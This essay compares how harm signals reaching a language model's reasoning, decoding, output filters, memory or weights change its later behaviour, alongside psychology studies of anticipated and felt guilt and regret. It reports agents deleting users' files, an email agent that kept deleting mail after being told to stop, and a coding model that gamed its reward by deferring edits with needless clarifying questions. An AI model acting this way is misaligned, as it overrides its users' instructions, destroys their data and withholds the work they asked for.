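# Harm signals before and after the act: which ones change a language model's later behaviour

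## Where a harm signal can act on a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Companies offer these models as chat assistants and, increasingly, as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. Some of what these systems write or do causes harm, and developers have many ways to feed information about that harm back to the model. A harm signal is any information that an output or action is or would be harmful, in a form that can influence the model. An anticipatory signal, such as a written self-critique of a plan or a predicted harm score, arrives before the model completes the output or action. A retrospective signal, such as a user's correction, a confession by the model or a round of retraining on the bad output, arrives afterwards.

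A harm signal can change what a model does whether it comes before or after the act. How long the change lasts depends mostly on which part of the system the signal reaches.

### How a model writes, and what it keeps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model reads at the next step. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe this in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. The state *s* is the prompt plus every token so far, the action *a* is the next token, and the policy π(a | s) is the probability of that token in that state. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities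 for all its tokens.

The probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are numbers learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections in the model's network, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. The context is the text the model can read while it answers, including instructions, earlier turns, stored notes and the results of commands. Adding a single sentence to the context can change the answer, because the same weights then give different probabilities.

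A language model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual model lifecycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, with updates only in separate later phases. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* points out. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has looked the name up in a separate database and placed it in the context. Information from one conversation therefore reaches the next only if software stores it as text or a developer trains it into the weights.

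Cursor, which makes a code editor, has greatly shortened the gap between use and training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' reactions to its coding model Composer, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases a new version, as often as every five hours. The learning still happens between versions, so a user who corrects Composer keeps working with the same version until the next release.

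### An example: freeing disk space

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space. The agent might delete unsaved files, ask the user what to remove, or move files to an archive. The table gives each action an illustrative probability and an expected harm from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst case).

| Action | Probability | Expected harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unsaved files | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
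| Ask the user | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive files | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Each probability covers a whole action, so the 0.20 is the total probability of all token sequences that amount to a deletion. The policy's expected harm is the sum of the last column, 0.21. Deletion accounts for about six-sevenths of that, although the agent deletes only one time in five. Asking has no expected harm, but it frees no space until the user replies. A signal that measures harm alone would favour an agent that always asks.

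Similar cases have happened. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), described a handful of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In the most common case, the agent had full access to the machine and no sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what an agent can touch). To set up a temporary directory, it tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

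### Five control points

A harm signal can act on a language model at five places, called control points. In chronological order, they are the reasoning before the answer, the choice of the next token, the finished output, the memory and the weights. Researchers already divide safety methods in a similar way. For example, *CARE* (2025) separates training from interventions during use, which either change the context, token scores or reasoning, or filter the finished response.

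Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A harm signal at this point is a piece of text, such as "the folder holds unsaved work" in the agent's plan. Every later token depends on the context, so the signal can have an effect for as long as that text stays in the context. If the software drops the reasoning after the answer, the signal can affect later output only through the answer. The weights determine how much the warning lowers the probability of deletion, so the model may write an accurate warning and still issue a command that deletes the folder.

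A signal can instead act directly on the choice of the next token. Extra software adjusts the model's scores for the candidate tokens before one is picked and leaves the weights unchanged. Value-guided decoding bases these adjustments on an estimate of how harmful the finished result will be. CoCA, which *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, computes the scores with and without a safety prompt and amplifies the difference, so it needs no such estimate. Each adjustment directly affects only one token. When the software is turned off, the model goes back to its original policy, but the tokens already chosen remain in the context and can still affect what it writes. For example, an agent that has started writing a question to the user will probably finish it.

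Once an output is finished, a signal can block it, replace it or send it back for revision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they require extra computation and that some attacks defeat them. A filter on its own does not change the policy, so even if it blocks the deletion today, the probability that the agent proposes the same deletion tomorrow is still 0.20. The filter's verdict can influence the agent's next step only if the verdict enters the context.

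Whether a harm signal can still prevent damage by an agent depends largely on when the agent's action becomes final. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, and keeps snapshots that let the agent detect and undo its own mistakes. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected themselves in 8, and the user could still review every effect. The test is small, but the design seems right because staging delays permanent changes, so a signal that would otherwise come too late can still save the file.

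Memory, meaning text stored outside the weights, carries a signal beyond the conversation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context, according to its documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*. Knowledge carries over between sessions in instruction files that the user writes and in notes that the agent writes from the user's corrections and preferences. A note such as "never delete files in this folder without asking" can last until somebody edits or deletes it, but it has no effect until the software reads it back into the context, and even then the agent may not act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether an agent can recall a stored preference and whether it acts on it, and gives the example of an agent that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

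The last control point is the weights. A developer can retrain the model in response to its outputs, so that the same context produces different probabilities. The change applies to every conversation with the new version, without a reminder in the context. It lasts until later training alters it, which can happen by accident. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the weights that encode safe behaviour are not isolated from those that encode everything else. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because developers can't reliably remove one bad lesson from the weights the way a user can delete a bad note.

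A change in the weights doesn't ensure that the model learned the intended lesson. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts and found that training on bare statements taught them to recite a fact without being able to use it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between recitation and use from 27.4 to 5.4 points. The study tested facts rather than rules about harm, so its result is only a caution here. Composer is closer to the disk-space example. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and Jackson and colleagues report that it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed and changed the reward. In the disk-space example, the same fault would push the 0.50 for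 asking towards 1, which would look like a success if only harm were measured.

### Three meanings of "future behaviour"

A claim that a signal "changes future behaviour" can refer to the rest of the current answer, to later steps that share its context or memory, or to all later conversations. A method can work well for one of these and have no effect on another.

| Control point | Rest of this answer | Later steps sharing the context or memory | All later conversations |
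|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Yes | While the text stays in the context | No |
| Next token | Yes, while the method runs | Through the tokens already chosen | No |
| Finished output | Only by revising it | If the verdict or correction enters the context | No |
| Memory | Only if the software reads the note back in time | Yes, when the software reads the note back | Only those that use the same store |
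| Weights | No | Only after a switch to the new version | Yes, with the new version |

The middle column matters most for agents, because one task may take hundreds of steps. It is also less dependable than it looks, because a context has a maximum size. When a long task fills it, many agents compact it, replacing the older text with something shorter. A larger context delays this, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it still provides no lasting storage between sessions.

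An action's effects can also persist outside the model. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes text generation as a process with no outside world, where only the growing text changes. That is a fair simplification for a chatbot, but a coding agent also changes files on a disk. A file it deletes stays deleted after the conversation ends, even though the model's policy is unchanged.

### The removal test

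In the removal test, a tester takes the harm signal away and checks whether the improved behaviour remains. In the disk-space example, the tester would measure how often the agent deletes files with no signal (0.20), with the signal (say 0.05), and again after removing it. If the rate returns to 0.20, the improvement depended on the signal's presence. If it stays near 0.05, something left in the system now maintains the improvement.

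Switching a harm signal off halfway through an answer is a weak test of whether it changed the model's weights, because its effects can persist without such a change. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), which controls a model by modifying its internal activations, includes a setting that intervenes only while the model processes the prompt. The altered computation stays in the model's cache and can keep affecting the text that follows. A strict test starts a new conversation with an empty memory and no filter or special decoder, so any improvement that remains must be in the weights.

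An agent can also avoid doing harm in a test by chance. If it has a 0.20 probability of deleting files on each run, it has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of completing ten independent runs without a deletion, so ten clean runs are only weak evidence that it won't delete files. The chance of thirty clean runs is about 1 in 800.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, accidentally ran something like a removal test. She had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Willison quotes her as saying "it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting mail and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records the same account.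 The evidence is suggestive at best, because the inbox changed along with the instruction and the explanation is Yue's own. Still, the deletions are what we would expect if the agent's restraint existed only in its context.

A method that fails the removal test can still be useful. A filter that runs on every output, for example, can prevent harm for years without teaching the model anything. But the protection from such a method is only as reliable as whatever keeps its signal in place.

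### Why compare models with people

Psychologists have studied a similar question in humans. The guilt or regret a person expects to feel can affect a choice before they make it, and the guilt or remorse they feel after doing wrong can affect their next choice. This research includes methods for separating the two effects and cases where a signal changed what people intended but not what they did. The comparison is only about function and does not require assuming that a model feels anything.

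A harm signal may fail to change later behaviour because the model doesn't remember it. A person who wipes a colleague's files on Monday still remembers it on Thursday without a written reminder. Transformer attributes this partly to the hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly without overwriting old ones, and notes that current language models have nothing that does its job. The article compares them to the protagonist of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A deployed model that wiped the files on Monday starts Thursday's conversation with the same 0.20 unless it can read a note about the incident or a new version has replaced it.

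Findings about anticipated guilt should transfer to language models more easily than findings about remorse, because anticipation can affect a decision as it is being made. Remorse affects later decisions, and for a model somebody has to build the link between one occasion and the next. Retraining has no close human counterpart, because one change to the weights alters every later conversation with that version, including those with people who never saw the original mistake.

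## How anticipated guilt and regret affect human choices

A person about to delete a colleague's files may imagine how bad they would feel if the colleague needed them, and decide to ask first. Psychologists call the imagined feeling anticipated guilt when it concerns a wrong done to someone else, and anticipated regret when it concerns a choice that turns out worse than an alternative. Both are predictions of a later emotion, though making the prediction can itself be unpleasant. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) distinguishes anticipated regret from emotions such as fear, which people feel while they consider a future event.

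People who expect to feel more regret or guilt tend to choose differently from people who expect less. In experiments, though, prompting people to think about regret usually has little or no effect on what they do later.

### Regret theory

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory, a mathematical account of choice. In it, people care about what they get and also about what they would have got by choosing differently. Suppose a person must choose between options A and B without knowing which of several states of the world is the true one. State j has probability p_j. In that state the options would give outcomes with utilities a_j and b_j, where utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome taken on its own. The value of option A is then

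V(A) = Σ p_j [a_j + R(a_j − b_j)]

and the value of B is the same expression with a and b exchanged. The function R is zero when the two outcomes are equally good. It is negative when the chosen option did worse, which is regret, and positive when it did better, which the theory calls rejoicing. Without R, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose someone clearing a shared disk finds an old folder, and there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody needs it. They can delete it at once or check with its owner first. Checking has a utility of 0 either way. Deleting has a utility of 5 if nobody needs the folder, because it saves the trouble of checking, and −40 if somebody does. Regret is R(d) = −d²/100 when the chosen option does worse than the other by d, and this example leaves out rejoicing.

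| Option | Nobody needs it (0.9) | Somebody needs it (0.1) | Expected utility | Expected regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 5, no regret | −40, regret 16 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Check first | 0, regret 0.25 | 0, no regret | 0 | 0.225 | −0.225 |

The person would delete the folder if they considered only expected utility, but anticipating regret leads them to check first, even though the probabilities and outcomes are the same.

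The reversal happens because regret grows faster than the shortfall. A shortfall of 40 is eight times a shortfall of 5, but it causes 64 times the regret. If regret were proportional to the shortfall, at r per unit, deleting would lead by 0.5 × (1 + r), so stronger regret would only widen its lead. The reversal also depends on how strong the regret is. Someone who felt a third of the regret in the table would still delete, by a margin of about 0.04.

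Regret in this theory requires a comparison with the option not taken. People often never learn how that option would have turned out, which spares them the regret. In the regret lotteries that Brewer and colleagues describe, however, even people who never signed up find out whether they would have won.

Regret theory covers only part of what people call regret, because it has no term for regret over a choice made without a real alternative. Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, ran two experiments, each with 336 participants, about a woman making an important career decision. Participants attributed strong regret to her when circumstances forced her choice, whether things went well or badly, but when she chose freely, they did so only if the outcome was bad.

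### Links to intention and links to behaviour

Most research on anticipated regret is about health. In a typical study, researchers ask people how much they would regret missing a vaccination, then ask whether they intend to get one or record whether they did. *Anticipated regret as an additional predictor in the theory of planned behaviour* (Sandberg and Conner, 2008) pooled studies based on a theory that predicts behaviour from people's attitudes, the social pressure they perceive and their sense of control. Adding anticipated regret to these factors improved the prediction of intentions. Brewer and colleagues later pooled 81 studies with 45,618 participants. *Advantages of Anticipated Emotions over Anticipatory Emotions and Cognitions in Health Decisions* (Xu and Guo, 2019) covered anticipated emotions more broadly, but found only ten studies of them.

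| Meta-analysis | Correlation with intention | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Conner | .47 (25 studies, 11,254 people) | .28 (8 studies, 2,035 people) |
| Brewer and colleagues | .50 (80 effect sizes) | .29 (48 effect sizes) |
| Xu and Guo | .38 | .48 |

Anticipated regret accounts for a quarter of the variation in people's intentions (a correlation of .50) and about 8 per cent of the variation in their behaviour (a correlation of .29). Xu and Guo found a stronger link with behaviour than with intentions, but their figures come from so few studies that the larger analysis should carry more weight.

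In Brewer and colleagues' analysis, people who expected to regret doing something were less likely to do it (−.28), and those who expected to regret not doing it were more likely to do it (.29). Intentions were more closely tied to expected regret than to worry or to people's estimates of how likely or severe the harm would be. Behaviour, however, was no more closely tied to expected regret than to estimated likelihood. The links with expected regret were about as strong whether the harm would fall on the person or on someone else, such as their child.

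None of this shows that expecting regret causes the behaviour. Someone who gets a flu shot every year will probably also say that they would regret missing one, and habit could explain both. Brewer and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the links were at least as strong in studies that measured expected regret first and behaviour later. This makes it less likely that people adjust their expected regret to fit what they have already done, but it doesn't rule out an old habit that shapes both.

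### What happens when researchers prompt regret

If expecting regret changes behaviour, getting people to think about regret should change it too. Researchers usually test this by adding a question or two about regret to a questionnaire and sending it to a random part of the sample.

In 2009, Sandberg and Conner tested whether asking women about regret would increase attendance among those due for cervical screening. O'Carroll, Chambers and colleagues (2015) recount the results in *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening (ARTICS)*. Attendance was 21 per cent among women who got no questionnaire and 26 per cent among those who got one, whether or not it included two questions about regret. Among women who returned the questionnaire, however, 65 per cent of those asked about regret attended, against 44 per cent of those not asked. O'Carroll and colleagues call the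 65 per cent a remarkable effect, but the women chose whether to reply, so this comparison is not randomised. The two questionnaire groups had the same overall attendance, so the regret questions may have changed who replied rather than who attended.

O'Carroll and colleagues then ran a much larger trial in the Scottish bowel screening programme, which posts a test kit to adults aged 50 to 74. They analysed 59,366 people. Of those who got the standard letter alone, 57.3 per cent returned the kit, compared with 56.9 per cent of those who also got a health questionnaire and 57.4 per cent of those who got the same questionnaire plus two regret questions. Only about a third of the people who received a questionnaire sent it back, so any effect on those who read it would look small in the whole group.

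The researchers did find a gain among people who returned the questionnaire and had a less than strong intention to do the test. In this group, 84.6 per cent of those asked the regret questions returned the kit, compared with 80.4 per cent of those not asked. A prompt would plausibly help the undecided most, since people with a firm intention have little room to improve. But the questionnaire opened with a regret question and measured intention afterwards, so the prompt could have influenced who counted as undecided.

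Prompting people to think about regret can also coincide with worse results. O'Carroll, Shepherd and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipated regret and organ donor registration*, randomised 14,509 people, 9,139 of whom were not yet registered as donors. Six months later, 6.39 per cent of the unregistered people who had answered only basic questions had signed up, against 4.51 per cent of those who had also answered questions about regret. The second group had also answered questions about their feelings and attitudes towards donation, and the researchers suspect that some of these prompted unpleasant thoughts about it. The result is therefore evidence against the whole questionnaire more than against the regret questions. *Testicular self-examination*, a 2024 article on regret and relief, mentions another possible explanation, reactance, which is the tendency to resist when one feels pushed. Brewer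 and colleagues' pilot work on vaccination raised the same concern, so they expressed the regret through a quotation from a local parent instead of addressing readers directly.

*Regrets?* (2016), a conference summary of three large trials, adds a trial of 856 women who had missed a breast screening appointment. The simple regret prompt did not significantly increase the target behaviour in any of the three trials.

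Small studies show larger changes in what people say they will do. In *The Effect of Anticipated Regret on Flu Vaccination Campaigns*, 55 people who saw a message about regret reported a stronger intention to get vaccinated than 55 who did not (2.91 against 1.96). Twelve people in the regret group had been vaccinated the year before, compared with five in the other group, which could account for some of the difference.

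In *Testing autonomous motivation as a mechanism of anticipated regret intervention techniques*, Baldwin, Rochefort and Rothman (2025) asked some of their 263 students to write about why they might regret skipping a flu shot. Others rated statements about regret, and a control group did neither. Writing about regret made students more likely to see vaccination as something they personally wanted, but neither task clearly raised their intention to get vaccinated or the vaccination rate. By the following spring, 36 per cent of the writers, 38 per cent of the raters and 32 per cent of the controls reported having had the shot. Each group had fewer than 90 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

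In most of these trials, the prompt was gone by the time people acted. The Scottish letter arrived two weeks before the kit, and the students in Baldwin and colleagues' trial had months after the prompt to get vaccinated. This resembles the last stage of a removal test, except that nobody measured behaviour while the prompt was in front of people. The trials are good evidence that one reminder about regret has little lasting effect, but much weaker evidence about regret that comes to mind at the moment of choice.

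### Anticipated guilt

Many of the health decisions in this research mainly affect the person making them. Guilt is more relevant to harm to others, but the evidence about its effect on behaviour is more limited.

In *Why Bad Feelings Predict Good Behaviours*, Escadas, Jalali and Farhangmehr (2019) asked 201 people in northern Portugal, most of them students, to consider three ethical situations each, giving 603 cases. The situations were photocopying a copyrighted book, switching price tags in a shop and keeping extra money that a bank cashier had handed over by mistake. Participants rated how they would feel after acting ethically and unethically, then answered questions about their judgement, intentions and behaviour. Anticipated guilt alone accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in intentions and 49 per cent in behaviour. When the researchers included guilt and pride in the same analysis,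 pride had no statistically significant link to behaviour.

Forty-nine per cent corresponds to a correlation of about .70, far above the .29 for regret and health behaviour. Much of the gap probably comes from the method. Participants rated their own behaviour on a single statement about habits, such as "I usually switch price tags in stores". Someone who often photocopies books may have learned that it doesn't make them feel guilty, so the habit may explain the low guilt. The analysis also pooled three very different acts. If most students photocopy books without feeling guilty and hardly any would switch a price tag, pooling produces a strong correlation even if guilt doesn't predict which students commit each act.

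A few experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. Escadas and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Steenhaut and Van Kenhove in which heightening anticipated guilt strengthened consumers' ethical intentions. *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping* (Erlandsson and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2014 experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which putting an animated face on a tree or a light bulb increased both anticipated guilt and environmentally friendly behaviour. The face might also have affected behaviour in other ways, for instance by attracting attention.

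Erlandsson and colleagues studied when people expect to feel guilty. They wrote scenarios in which somebody needs help and varied how responsible the reader would be for giving it. As an illustration, they describe a blood shortage in which donating would take either 30 minutes or about four hours. Other versions changed who had caused the problem, how close the victim was to the reader or whether the reader had made a promise. Across four studies, people expected more guilt for not helping when their responsibility was high. The good feeling they expected from helping did not rise with responsibility, and in some comparisons it was stronger when responsibility was low. People seem to expect guilt when they fail in a duty and satisfaction when they do more than duty requires.

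These were imagined situations, and nobody had to help. Still, the pattern suggests that someone who thinks a harm is another person's responsibility may expect to feel little guilt about it, however serious the harm is.

### Judging future acts more harshly

People also appear to hold themselves to a stricter standard before an act than after it. *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions* (Sjåstad and Baumeister, 2019) reports four studies of this with 915 participants. In the first, Norwegian students thought about either the next five years or the past five, and rated how much they should face negative consequences for choices that harmed others. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 6.85 for future choices and 5.34 for past ones.

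The second study used American adults with an average age of 34 and a time span of one year, because students might reasonably excuse what they did at 17. It asked about "moral shortcuts" such as minor misreporting of taxes. Participants again assigned more blame and punishment to future acts than to past ones (6.29 against 5.11). They also expected more guilt and bad feeling over future shortcuts than other participants recalled over past ones (6.58 against 4.94), and in a statistical model this difference accounted for about two-thirds of the harsher judgement. Sjåstad and Baumeister think the harshness is useful because a person can still prevent a future misdeed. This fits Baumeister's feedback theory, in which felt emotions mainly teach people what to expect from later choices.

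The same study gives a reason to doubt that anticipating guilt makes people behave better. People thinking about the coming year anticipated more guilt and thought they deserved more punishment than people looking back, but they expected to take moral shortcuts about as often as the other group said they had (5.78 and 5.48, a difference well within chance). The two groups may also have had different acts in mind, since one was remembering real shortcuts and the other was imagining them.

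### Shame, pride and wrong predictions

Anticipating a bad feeling can fail to help people resist temptation, even at the moment they face it. Patrick, Chun and MacInnis (2009), in *Affective forecasting and self-control*, asked people facing a tempting food to anticipate either pride at resisting it or shame at giving in. Those who anticipated pride ate less. Anticipating shame did not help, and the researchers think this is because it kept people's attention on the food. Escadas and colleagues found the opposite for guilt and pride. The eating study has the advantage of measuring what people did, but it does not show that pride always works better, because overeating wrongs nobody else, and shame concerns the whole self whereas guilt concerns a particular act.

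People can also be wrong about how they will feel. In *Looking Forward to Looking Backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) compared the regret that people predicted with the regret that others reported. Subway riders overestimated how much worse they would feel after narrowly missing a train than after missing it by a wide margin. The researchers argue that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

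These overestimates are common but not universal. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which people predicted their emotions accurately or underestimated them. Experience doesn't reliably correct the errors. According to *The hedonic expectancy gap*, one reason is that people may remember their earlier predictions as more accurate than they were.

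Whether overestimating regret is harmful depends on whose interests are at stake. Suppose the person deciding whether to delete the folder checks first because they predict the full regret in the table, but would feel only a third of it. By their own values, deleting at once would have been slightly better, but the check does not harm the folder's owner. Sjåstad and Baumeister suggest that exaggeration may be part of how anticipation works, since people try harder to avoid weeks of intense guilt than a brief twinge.

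### When anticipation can change a choice

Anticipated regret can affect a choice only if the person thinks of the possible bad outcome. Someone who never considers that the folder might matter sees a gain of 5 from deleting it and expects no regret to offset that gain. A prompt can fairly easily bring the bad outcome to mind. When Baldwin and colleagues asked students to write about a missed flu shot, 92 per cent expressed at least some regret.

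The person must then predict the outcome and the feeling, but only roughly. In the folder example, any predicted regret above about 36 per cent of the amount in the table leads to the same choice. The dangerous errors are those that put the prediction below that threshold, such as expecting no guilt because somebody else is responsible for the files.

Finally, the expected feeling has to influence the person's choice strongly enough when they act. In the Scottish trial, people's disgust at the idea of collecting a stool sample helped to predict whether they returned the kit, even after the researchers controlled for intention. A person can expect to regret skipping the test, fully intend to do it, and still not return the kit.

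## What felt guilt and remorse change in people

A person who deletes an old folder and then learns that a colleague needed it may feel guilt or remorse over the harm, or regret over the choice. These feelings can influence how the person treats the colleague now and what they do with the next old folder they find.

In simple games, people who regret a choice are more likely to choose differently the next time, though not always more wisely. There is much weaker evidence that guilt over harming someone else keeps people from doing it again.

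### The feedback theory of emotion

In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue that emotions seldom directly cause the behaviour that follows them, although people often explain behaviour that way, as in "he ran because he was afraid". Fully conscious fear involves changes throughout the body and takes seconds or even minutes to develop, which is too slow for someone facing a tiger. A much simpler reaction, the sense that the animal is bad, arises in about a tenth of a second and can get the person moving. In their view, the slower emotion is useful mainly afterwards, because it helps the person learn.

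Baumeister and colleagues illustrate this with guilt. Someone distresses a friend and feels guilty. The guilt draws their attention back to the event, so they work out what they did wrong and what they could have done instead. The lesson can change one of the if-then rules that guide everyday actions. After the loss of the colleague's folder, for example, "if a folder looks old, delete it" might become "if a folder looks old, ask its owner". The person also remembers a link between the act and the bad feeling, which the researchers call an affective residue.

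When a similar choice comes up, the residue returns as a brief twinge, along with the memory and the new rule. The person imagines the options and chooses based on how they expect to feel after each one. Felt guilt therefore changes later behaviour mainly by teaching the person what to anticipate. The theory also allows the twinge to mark an option as a bad idea, so that the person avoids it without imagining anything further.

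Baumeister and colleagues conclude that anticipating an emotion is, in a sense, more important than having it. Ideally, a person would expect strong guilt, so that it influenced the decision, and then recover quickly from any actual guilt, because strong emotion can spoil the next decision. This fits the finding that people often overestimate their future regret. The theory would also explain why nobody can stop feeling guilty at will, since people who could would have little need to change what they do. But these arguments describe how a well-designed system of emotions would work, and guilt could have the purpose of changing behaviour and still often fail to change it.

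### Repair and reform

After harming someone, a person can try to put the harm right (repair) or become less likely to do the same thing again (reform). Someone who deletes a colleague's folder, restores it from a backup, and later deletes another without asking has repaired the harm without reforming. For a language model, repair would be fixing a bad output, and reform would be a lasting change in policy. An experiment that measures apologies or gifts after a wrong can show repair, but to show reform it has to give people a similar choice again.

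Psychologists have long linked guilt to repair. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* summarises Tangney and Dearing's account, in which guilt motivates people to apologise, undo the harm or compensate for it, while shame tends to make them avoid others or lash out, because a person's whole self is hard to change. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* extends this reasoning to reform, because a particular behaviour is easier to change than a whole character. This is a good reason to expect guilt to bring about reform, but it is not a measurement of whether guilt does so.

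How people remember a wrong may affect whether they try to make up for it. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* describes research by Conway and Peetz in which people who recalled a past immoral act in specific terms later did something good, such as helping others. Those who recalled one in abstract terms tended to behave consistently with it. Remembering "I deleted Ana's folder" might therefore lead to a favour, while remembering "I am careless with other people's things" might lead to more carelessness. However, the favour need not be for Ana, and it doesn't make the person less likely to delete another folder.

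A guilty person may apologise or otherwise repair harm partly because they expect it to bring relief. Baumeister and colleagues point out that people in a bad mood often do things they expect to make them feel better, which can look as if the emotion caused the act directly. If the relief comes before the person has worked out what went wrong, they might repair the harm but learn little from it, though this is a guess based on the theory.

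### Guilt, shame and reoffending

To find evidence of reform, researchers must follow people long enough to see whether they repeat the offence. Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, followed 476 jail inmates. Shortly after the inmates entered jail, the researchers assessed how prone they were to guilt, shame and blaming others. A year after the inmates' release, the researchers interviewed 332 and obtained official arrest records for 446.

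Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend during that year. Proneness to shame made no clear difference overall, apparently because it had opposing effects. Inmates prone to shame were more inclined to blame others, which in turn predicted more reoffending. But those who felt shame without blaming others were less likely to end up in jail again, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*.

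This study usefully measured what people did after release. But proneness to guilt is a general tendency, and the researchers did not test whether remorse over a particular crime prevented the next one. Guilt-prone people probably expect more guilt before an act and feel more afterwards, so either the expectation or the feeling could explain the lower rate of reoffending. Guilt-prone inmates may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to guilt. The interviews covered only 70 per cent of the original group. Arrest records covered 94 per cent, but they miss crimes the police did not detect.

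### Children who feel regret

Regret is easier to study than guilt because researchers can safely offer people the same choice twice. *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?* (O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney, 2014) reports four experiments that did this with 326 children. Each child chose one of two boxes and won one token to exchange for stickers. The experimenter then revealed ten tokens in the other box, whichever box the child had chosen. In a comparison pair, both boxes held one token. The researchers counted a child as feeling regret if they felt sadder after seeing the ten tokens but not after seeing the equal prize.

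The next day, the experimenter told the children that the same prizes were in the same boxes and reminded them which boxes they had chosen. Before each choice, the child received a token that could be spent to switch boxes. The best strategy was to spend the token to switch to the box with ten tokens, and to keep the original box in the comparison pair.

In the first experiment, with children aged five, seven and nine, 33 of the 48 who had felt regret followed this strategy, compared with 5 of the 30 who had not. Older children were more likely both to feel regret and to follow the strategy, so age alone could explain the link. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment twice with six- and seven-year-olds. In the first repeat, 68 per cent of the children who had felt regret followed the strategy (26 of 38), compared with 31 per cent of the others (10 of 32). In the second, the figures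 were 62 per cent (38 of 61) and 35 per cent (18 of 52). The link remained after the researchers controlled for age and, in the second repeat, also for vocabulary.

In the final experiment, the researchers asked the children what was in each box just before they chose again. The table shows how often six- and seven-year-olds paid to switch.

| Experiment | Felt regret the day before? | Switched to ten tokens | Switched for no gain |
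|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | 37 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| First group | No | 18 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Second group | Yes | 53 of 61 | 19 of 61 |
| Second group | No | 36 of 52 | 21 of 52 |
| With memory questions | Yes | 35 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| With memory questions | No | 21 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

When asked the memory questions, nearly all the children switched to the ten tokens, whether or not they had felt regret. All but one answered correctly about that pair of boxes, so the children who chose badly in the earlier experiments had probably not forgotten the ten tokens. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that regret makes children think of the earlier outcome without being asked, and that a question can prompt the same thought in children who felt no regret. Similarly, a note that a language model agent stores but never reads doesn't affect its later behaviour.

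The questions didn't improve every choice. Of the 24 children who had felt no regret, 15 still paid a token to exchange one token for another, about half of them because they wanted a different box. The experiments also can't show that regret caused the better choices, because the researchers didn't control which children felt it. O'Connor and colleagues cite a study in which children who were better at switching between rules were more likely to feel regret in a similar game. That ability might produce both the regret and the better choice.

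### Regret that changes choices without anticipation

The children's ages are a problem for the feedback theory. Children begin to feel regret between about five and seven, but in an earlier study that O'Connor and colleagues describe, they began to take future regret into account only at nine or ten, and even then only 44 per cent did. If six-year-olds can't anticipate regret, the regret they felt must have influenced their choices in some other way.

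This is a strong objection to the claim that felt emotions work mainly by teaching people to anticipate them. It counts less against the theory's shorter route, because a child can avoid a box that now seems bad without predicting any feeling.

*Once bitten, twice shy* (Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante, 2015) raises a second objection and also shows that regret can make choices worse. In the first study, 105 students played blackjack, a card game in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Each round had a prize of €5. The researchers rigged the cards so that everyone reached 18. Ninety students sensibly stopped there, and the dealer won with 19.

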